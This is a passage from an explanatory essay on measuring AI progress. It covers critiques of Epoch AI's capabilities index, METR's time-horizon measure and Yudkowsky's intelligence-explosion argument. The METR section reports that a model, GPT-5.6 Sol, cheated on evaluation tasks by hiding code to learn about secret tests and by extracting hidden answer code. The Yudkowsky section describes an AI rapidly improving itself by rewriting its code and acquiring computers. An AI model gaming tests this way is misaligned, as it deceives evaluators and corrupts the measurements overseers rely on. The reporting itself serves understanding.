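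Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve would alter the gaps between neighbouring models without much affecting the overall trend. He objects more strongly to the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. A coding test might have many easy problems and a few nearly impossible ones, while a science test has equal numbers of problems at every difficulty. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models. The ECI would then be an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense, and nobody could tell from it whether progress had sped up.

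This objection rules out precise claims, such as that progress became 1.95 times as fast rather than 1.6 times. It has less force against the claim that progress sped up at all. Lewis grants that people can judge some intervals roughly, and that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in some deliberately absurd transformation of it. He also proposes a distortion that set in at about the same time as the break, which would be a more serious threat to it.

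### Did the tests produce the break?

People who design and choose benchmarks want tests that separate current models. Epoch AI's collection prioritizes benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, so its contents change as models improve. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were starting to train models for such tasks. Lewis suggests the index may have shifted towards the skills in which the new models were improving most.

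Suppose models' knowledge always improves by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 2. An index that moves from tests of knowledge to tests of reasoning could then start rising twice as fast, even though neither skill sped up. The fit can correct for this if models that took both kinds of test differ more in their reasoning scores than in their knowledge scores. It then gives the reasoning tests a steeper slope α, so a given gain on them adds less to the index. The correction works fully only if enough models took both kinds of test and the formula is right for all of them.

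Lewis found the pattern that such a correction would produce. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. When he removed the penalty on large values, which holds the slopes down, the ratio rose to about 2. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates progress on the newer tests by roughly a third. Correcting for that would reduce the speed-up from 1.95 times to a little under 1.5 times. The steeper slopes alone therefore explain at most part of the break. The turn towards reasoning could explain all of it only if it also raised the capability estimates in ways that the slopes did not pick up.

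Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive and gives two innocent explanations for it. The new benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, and the index may have adjusted for this correctly. Or the slopes of the older benchmarks may look shallow because most models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them.

Before Lewis wrote, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already compared the ECI with three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. For each of the four measures, Epoch AI's analysts fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated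 the process.

The first three records showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted them best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the records nearly as well, so the analysts could not determine an exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark is unusual because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The data also include only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in slope reliably.

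Lewis argues that the same four results support his explanation. The only one without a break is WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout. The mathematics index contains only one benchmark from before 2024, whose slope is 30% to 40% shallower than those of its successors. METR's tasks also come from several collections, with the easier ones at the lower end. In his view, the three measures that show a break share a flaw, so they do not confirm one another.

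The evidence for a real speed-up is stronger in mathematics and programming than for AI capabilities in general. Developers can check answers in these two fields automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. A test that stayed fixed over many years, with enough easy and hard questions to measure models from both 2022 and 2026, would remove Lewis's doubt. Epoch AI says the shortage of such tests is the main limitation of its analysis.

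### When an index changes its tests

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is a simpler example of how the choice of tests can change a score. The index averages results from a set of tests that the company changes from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one, although the model had not become worse.

In an invented example, a model called Astra scores 90, 60 and 33 on three tests, for an average of 61. The company then replaces the first test with a harder one, on which Astra scores 66, and its average falls to 53. Replacing tests keeps the index useful, because a test on which every good model scores 90 no longer separates them, but it means that scores from different versions can't be compared directly. A new model that averaged 57 on the later version would appear worse than Astra with its old 61,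 although it beat Astra by four points on the same tests. A valid trend needs scores for all the models on the same version.

Epoch AI avoids a break of this size by fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150 when it adds benchmarks. The other scores can still move, because each new result changes the estimates for the benchmarks and so for every model tested on them. Between two editions of Epoch AI's figures, the score for Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, rose from 119.1 to 122.6. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the earlier edition and trailed it by a fraction of a point in the later one. Both differences are well within the margins of error, so the two models are better described as level.

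The ECI also depends on how the tests are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its weight without changing any questions or answers. Using results for individual questions would avoid this problem, but those results are often unavailable, so the researchers used each benchmark's overall score.

### Placing people on the scale

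A score of 150 has no meaning to someone who hasn't used the models around it. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking particular milestones and putting samples of different models' work side by side. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried instead to give the numbers a human reference. It collected published results of people on the same benchmarks and entered groups of people into the calculation as though they were models. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, it obtained these values:

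| People | When the best models reached their level | Value on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Top performers | not reached | 4.53 |
| Experts answering as a committee | not reached | 2.97 |
| Single experts in the field | 2025 | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | early 2024 | 1.54 |
| Average people | late 2022 | 0.55 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored level with the domain experts, and GPT-5, at 2.81 in this version of the fit, scored between the single experts and the committees. The order looks sensible, but the lab got it only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human scored above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

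The cause is that researchers had mostly given common-sense tests to ordinary people and hard science tests to experts. Models used to struggle with common sense, so the calculation treats those tests as difficult and gives ordinary people a lot of credit for passing them. Nobody had recorded how ordinary people do on the hard science tests, where low scores would have lowered their rating. The 8 benchmarks that the lab removed were mainly ones on which people do well and models have done poorly, so the remaining scale leaves out much of what people do better than models.

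Most of the human groups also have only two to four results. The value for top performers is based on one leading player of the geography game and one winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A single doctoral student in computer science represents the skilled generalists on the same mathematics test. The lab warns that a model that matches a domain expert on these tests cannot necessarily do an expert's job.

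In a follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the lab replaced the single capability with four, which it named after the benchmarks that depend on each most heavily. It restored the tests that people find easy, and the new version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. The results, from late August 2026 and so before GPT-6 Astra, depend on the skill:

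- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every group of people. The lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, since even people with doctorates in the subject averaged only 43% on one chemistry test.
- On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average human but not the experts.
- On long tasks that a model carries out by itself, they were just reaching the skilled generalist.
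- On older question-answering tests, people were ahead, but only of older models. Nobody had run these tests on the newest ones.

These results depend on assumptions that the lab had to add because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, which rules out the first attempt's strange ordering by assumption. It also made the calculation favour solutions in which models improve from one release to the next within a family. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles.

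## METR's time horizon: progress as a doubling time

METR based its measure on human performance from the start, whereas the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the ECI afterwards and had few human results to work with. METR pays professionals to do tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. The resulting time horizon is a length of human working time, so unlike an ECI score it has a true zero. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed version of its paper, reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster since 2024.

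### From timed people to a horizon

Most published horizons are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are very short tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), some of which take a person about a second. Another 157 come from HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems in machine-learning research. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

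METR first works out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

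The AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that the logarithm of task length replaces a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the scores of AI models, while METR measures it by how long people take.

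The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes if β is 1 and 7.5 minutes if β is 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

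### From minutes to days

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the enlarged suite. The first five rows of the table come from that edition, and METR measured the last two models later.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
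| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The dates are release dates, except for Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. In November, METR added much longer tasks to the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

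The intervals are often too wide to distinguish neighbouring models. GPT-5's interval contains the central estimates for both of o3's successors in the table up to Opus 4.5. But these errors are far too small to explain the rise from minutes to many hours.

### The start date decides the doubling time

How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models go into the calculation. METR published these figures in January 2026, and the last column converts the newer ones into growth per year:

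| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 raises the yearly growth almost fivefold without changing any model's result. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the three rows would agree apart from noise, so the difference is some evidence that growth sped up. But the later windows contain fewer models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported METR's original suggestion that growth had become faster in 2024.

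The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the new suite shortened it from 165 to 131 days, mainly because early models had shorter time horizons on the new tasks and recent ones had longer horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The full series also mixes the two suites, because METR did not test its three earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on the new one.

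Press reports often give a doubling time of about four months, which is close to the figure for models since 2023. Poleg, using METR's results file with data up to April 2026, gives 129 days for that window and 188 days for the whole series. Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but the original figure was seven months. Much of the difference between seven and four months comes from the start date, so readers who see the two figures in different articles may overestimate how much progress has sped up. The window since 2023 is probably the best compromise for describing recent growth, because it covers more models than the one since 2024 and avoids joining two suites.

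### Few tasks at the long end

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound.

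With so little data on long tasks, the estimates depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve fitted to those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The error had therefore inflated the horizons of strong models. It had also lowered those of weak models, which exaggerated the growth between them. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

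In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) then examined other choices that could have seemed just as reasonable. Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was the most sensitive to them:

| How the horizon is calculated | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
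| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |

Counting easy tasks as successes shortens the model's 50% horizon by a quarter, even though it improves the model's record. Under the logistic curve, a model with a long horizon should almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and those failures can be fitted only with a shallower curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and almost doubles the 80% horizon.

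The adjustment for human times addresses errors in the estimated task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR stresses that the size of this effect is very uncertain.

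The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and improved sharply on three others. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result just reflects how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the original suite, which had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that models' time horizons were passing through in 2025. In the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of METR's paper conceded that the time horizon uses data inefficiently and said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

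METR finds that most reasonable alternatives leave the horizon inside its confidence interval. But most of the alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons, so the published estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some models also cheat on the tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

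METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that much progress would take about 20 months, so the choice of scoring rule affects the result more than several generations of models do.

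Each rule has a defect. Counting the cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Counting it as failure avoids this but can understate what the model is capable of, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for such a model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

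The rate of cheating can also depend on the wording of the instructions. Under METR's standard scoring, a developer could therefore lengthen its next model's measured horizon by training the model to follow the rules, without making it better at programming.

### Hours or points?

On an ordinary chart, the ECI since September 2024 is a straight line, while the time horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that the two charts show almost the same progress on different axes. He compared each model's horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks that it completed. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the score, and the horizon doubled with about every 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 68% would therefore double the horizon three times, making it eight times as long.

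The figure is about 6 because of how the suite's tasks are distributed by length. There are roughly 16 doublings between one second and 20 hours. If test designers spread their tasks evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks, and a model whose horizon doubles will add about that much to its score. METR's tasks come fairly close to this pattern, though there are somewhat too few short ones. Steady gains in score then appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

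Lewis attributes the exponential to how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them tends to multiply, and a less able person takes several times as long as a more able one. Psychologists use this pattern to model how long people take on tests. METR saw large differences too, with its own engineers completing maintenance tasks on its code about ten times as fast as contractors did. On this view, a task's length depends on who does it, so a "two-hour task" might have been a one-hour or a four-hour task if METR had hired different people.

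If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, models that handle steadily harder tasks will have exponentially longer horizons. Lewis accepts that this relation is an empirical finding and that someone could still insist that hours are the true measure of capability. He tests that position on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes after METR's correction. If each extra minute stood for the same gain in capability, the 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 points of raw score.

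Lewis grants that the example is somewhat unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and close to the limit of what the task suite can measure. On the 80% horizon, its gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the gains before it combined, on both horizons, and the data for that step are better.

Any quantity that more than doubles in one step has this property, so the example is not evidence against exponential growth in task length. It shows that equal additions of hours are a poor measure of equal gains in capability. The choice of scale resembles the choice between odds and Elo points in chess. Hours are the natural unit for someone who wants to know how long a programming task a model can take over, but they don't settle whether AI capability itself is growing exponentially. METR's finding that an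 exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite doesn't settle this either, because it concerned the horizon in hours.

### One artefact behind two accelerations?

Using raw scores removes the steep upward curve, but the scores still rise faster from 2024 on. Lewis noticed that the faster rise begins at a score of about 25%, roughly where models have mastered the short SWAA tasks and begin to make progress on HCAST. He suspects that METR has in effect joined two benchmarks end to end, and that the second separates models more sharply than the first.

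This could happen because long tasks consist of many steps. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 99% to 99.5%. This barely changes its results on one-step tasks, but on a task that needs 100 such steps in a row, its success rate rises from about 37% to 61%. A model that improves at a constant rate could therefore gain few points while it is improving on the short tasks and many once it reaches the long ones, so the chart would bend upwards where the two meet.

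Lewis explains the ECI's bend in April 2024 similarly. In both series, harder multi-step tests began to affect the results just as developers began to release reasoning models, so the agreement between the two may not be independent evidence that progress sped up.

His explanation is supported by METR's original paper, where a fit to the HCAST tasks alone gave a steeper trend. It also accounts for the strange result that Opus 4.6's horizon shrinks when its failures on short tasks are removed. If short and long tasks need different slopes, a single curve fitted to both will have a slope somewhere in between, and removing the failures lets it follow the steeper slope of the long tasks.

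METR's version of that experiment also limits how much of the 2024 speed-up the compromise can explain. Removing the failures on short tasks substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6, but a distortion of the fit that produced the speed-up would have to affect the models of 2024 and 2025 too. Lewis could still be right if doubling the human time adds less difficulty for models among long tasks than among short ones, because the horizon would then grow faster even with a perfect fit. His argument casts doubt on the claim that progress is faster than it was before 2024, but not on the recent doubling times, which describe progress within the longer tasks.

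*METR Time Horizons* offers a different explanation: the faster pace is real but temporary. Developers were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizeable share of all computing costs. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### Clean tasks and messy work

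METR has repeatedly warned against overinterpreting its chart. In METR's (2026) notes on the measure's limitations, one of the main authors stands by the core results but thinks many people overstate their precision. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

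As its suite ran out of difficult tasks, METR broadened its methods. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested capabilities with five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, brings together METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were nevertheless rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

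Data from inside OpenAI point to a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. At those rates, the agents' 50% horizon on the company's real work would be a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's new suite. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the methods of estimating their length differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

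The evidence for a gap in level is stronger than the evidence that real work is improving slowly. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases his claim of slower growth on the 80% horizon between June and October, which is a short period, and higher reliability may be harder to achieve.

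## Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

A doubling time measures how fast something has grown but doesn't explain the growth, so it can't show what would happen if AI systems took over the research that produces it. That is the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report. Yudkowsky goes back to Good's argument that smart machines would design smarter ones, and asks how much further improvement a mind gets when it invests its gains in producing better minds. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and believes it is large enough for an intelligence explosion, but he does not put a number on it.

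### Optimization power and resources

Yudkowsky's short formula for intelligence, optimization power divided by resources used, describes a level of ability. Optimization power is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. The computer Deep Blue could do this in chess, reaching winning positions while the world champion, Garry Kasparov, tried to prevent them. The stronger an optimizer is, the fewer possible outcomes are as good as the one it reaches.

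Suppose two programs each search a million possible antenna designs. Program A computes for one hour and finds one of the best 1,000, a target of one in 1,000. Program B computes for ten hours and finds one of the best 10, a target of one in 100,000. If a one-in-1,000 target scores 1,000 and a one-in-100,000 target scores 100,000, A scores 1,000 per hour and B scores 10,000. If the score is instead the number of times each search halved the field, A scores about 10 and B about 16.6, so A does about six times as well per hour. The formula therefore can't rank the two programs until someone chooses a scale for optimization power.

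The 2013 report uses a longer version, "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" distinguishes people, who can learn new fields, from Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Yudkowsky then largely sets the definition aside, because the narrowness of a target corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record. He thinks pointing to the sort of thing brains do and studying observable kinds of growth is enough to discuss an intelligence explosion.

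### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

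For minds, k corresponds to the feedback strength from one round of improvement to the next. If the first improvement counts as 1, the total after n rounds is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

for any k other than 1. Small differences in k near 1 have large effects:

| k | Gain in the tenth round | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
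| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | 2.36 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

The starting capability is the same in all three rows, so the differences in growth come only from k. A system that starts at 100 points reaches 102, 106.5 or 115.9 after ten rounds. One that starts at 200 with the weakest feedback of the three (k = 0.5) ends at 202, well above all three results.

How fast a reaction grows also depends on the generation time, the time one round takes. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, so it took about 1,150 generations to double. This took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died down. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

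Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer improvements with short generation times, such as rewriting its own code or renting more computers, to slower ones such as building chip factories. An investment that multiplies its value by 1.001 every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if its owner can keep reinvesting, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can keep improving through such quick investments alone.

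Physicists can find k by counting neutrons, but for minds k depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose successive AI systems have capabilities of 10, 11, 11.9 and 12.71. Each gain is nine tenths of the one before, so k is 0.9. On a scale that doubles with every point, the same systems score 1,024, 2,048, 3,822 and 6,700. The second gain is now about 1.7 times the first, so k starts above 1. If the pattern continues, progress levels off at 20 on the first scale and at about a million on the second, where k eventually drops below 1 too. A k above 1 for a few rounds is therefore weak evidence of an explosion.

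The report describes three possible futures:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns are logarithmic, so 1,000 units of cognitive work might yield 3 units of improvement. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the yield only to 3.001, and the process soon stops.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems contribute to an economy that grows exponentially, as the world economy does now, and the growth rate rises gradually. No single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
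- **Explosion (prompt k far above 1).** One AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

### Chess programs and computer chips

Yudkowsky examines about a dozen records of growth to choose between these futures. Some are exponential and others are not, and he concludes that no single law of returns covers them all. He warns against picking whichever record resembles the future one already expects.

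Chess offers evidence for both sides. When an unchanged program gets exponentially more computing power, the number of moves it looks ahead grows linearly, and its Elo rating seems to rise linearly too. This pattern supports the argument for a fizzle. But better programs brought large gains without more hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. A 500-point lead corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, though ratings earned against different opponents are only roughly comparable.

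The returns to hardware also look poor partly because of the Elo scale, since a steady gain in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither Elo points nor the odds of winning give a value for k, because a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. People made all the software improvements, so the record shows what human effort and hardware can achieve in one field.

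Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, shows the returns to a much larger research effort. Intel spent exponentially more money and researchers' time on each generation of chips, but computing power grew even faster, so the returns, counted in operations, were more than proportional to the investment. Intel's researchers still had ordinary human brains, and faster chips didn't make them think faster.

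Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the researchers ran on the chips. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. The intervals add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite. He doesn't believe this literally, since physical limits and slow experiments would intervene. He also expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. He concludes only that a trend produced by researchers of constant speed should steepen once the researchers speed up.

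### What growing brains show

Yudkowsky relies most on the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer for the later ones. He uses intervals of 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. A critic could object that these species are just convenient markers and the second step may have been much smaller than the first. Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving but replies that brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires suggest progress at a steady or slightly rising pace.

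Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened in the later period, as competition among hominids came to depend more on it, so progress could have stayed steady even as returns fell. Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to limit how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the number of individuals. With an advantage of 3% and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time about 770 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time about 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen this steeply, the evolution of intelligence would have slowed drastically.

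Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, so brain size itself is not a scale of intelligence. The growth of hominid brains is evidence about marginal fitness returns, the extra reproductive success an animal gets from spending a little more energy on its brain.

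The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so larger brains must have added more surviving offspring than their energy use took away. This return combines the effect of brain size on thinking with the effect of thinking on reproduction, and we can't separate the two using fossils. Greater intelligence doesn't always lead to more children; the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of his time, had one. Sexual selection can also distort the relation. If everyone prefers the mate who seems slightly cleverer, a small mental advantage brings a large reproductive one, but this effect doesn't apply to an AI working on a technical problem.

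k could not be measured even from a perfect record of hominid intelligence, because natural selection improved the brains and *Homo erectus* did not redesign its own genes. Yudkowsky infers that if a blind process with constant methods could make steady progress, a mind that becomes a better designer with every improvement should make accelerating progress. This assumes that human or AI engineers would not find the later steps much harder than evolution did. In support, he points out that engineers can plan ahead and so reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as freely rotating wheels.

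Yudkowsky also discusses the objection that much of people's advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations. A species crosses that threshold only once, so an AI that starts with human knowledge might not gain as much again. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold, but he concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute such claims. The hominid evidence therefore counts against the idea that smarter minds always need exponentially more hardware or design effort, but it is much weaker evidence of how returns behave above the human level.

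The history of human science gives weaker support for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky suspects that the rate of real progress has stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He blames this mainly on poor organisation and slow communication, which copies of a single AI might avoid. But he accepts a less cynical explanation, that science may get harder as it advances, in which case AIs doing research would face the same obstacle.

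### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and the two met for a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange together with Yudkowsky's report ("foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff). They disagreed mainly over whether a single project could improve itself far beyond the rest of the world. Hanson did not deny that machines could surpass people. A reviewer on Econlib (2013) was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible, but agreed with him that it would arrive gradually and in many places.

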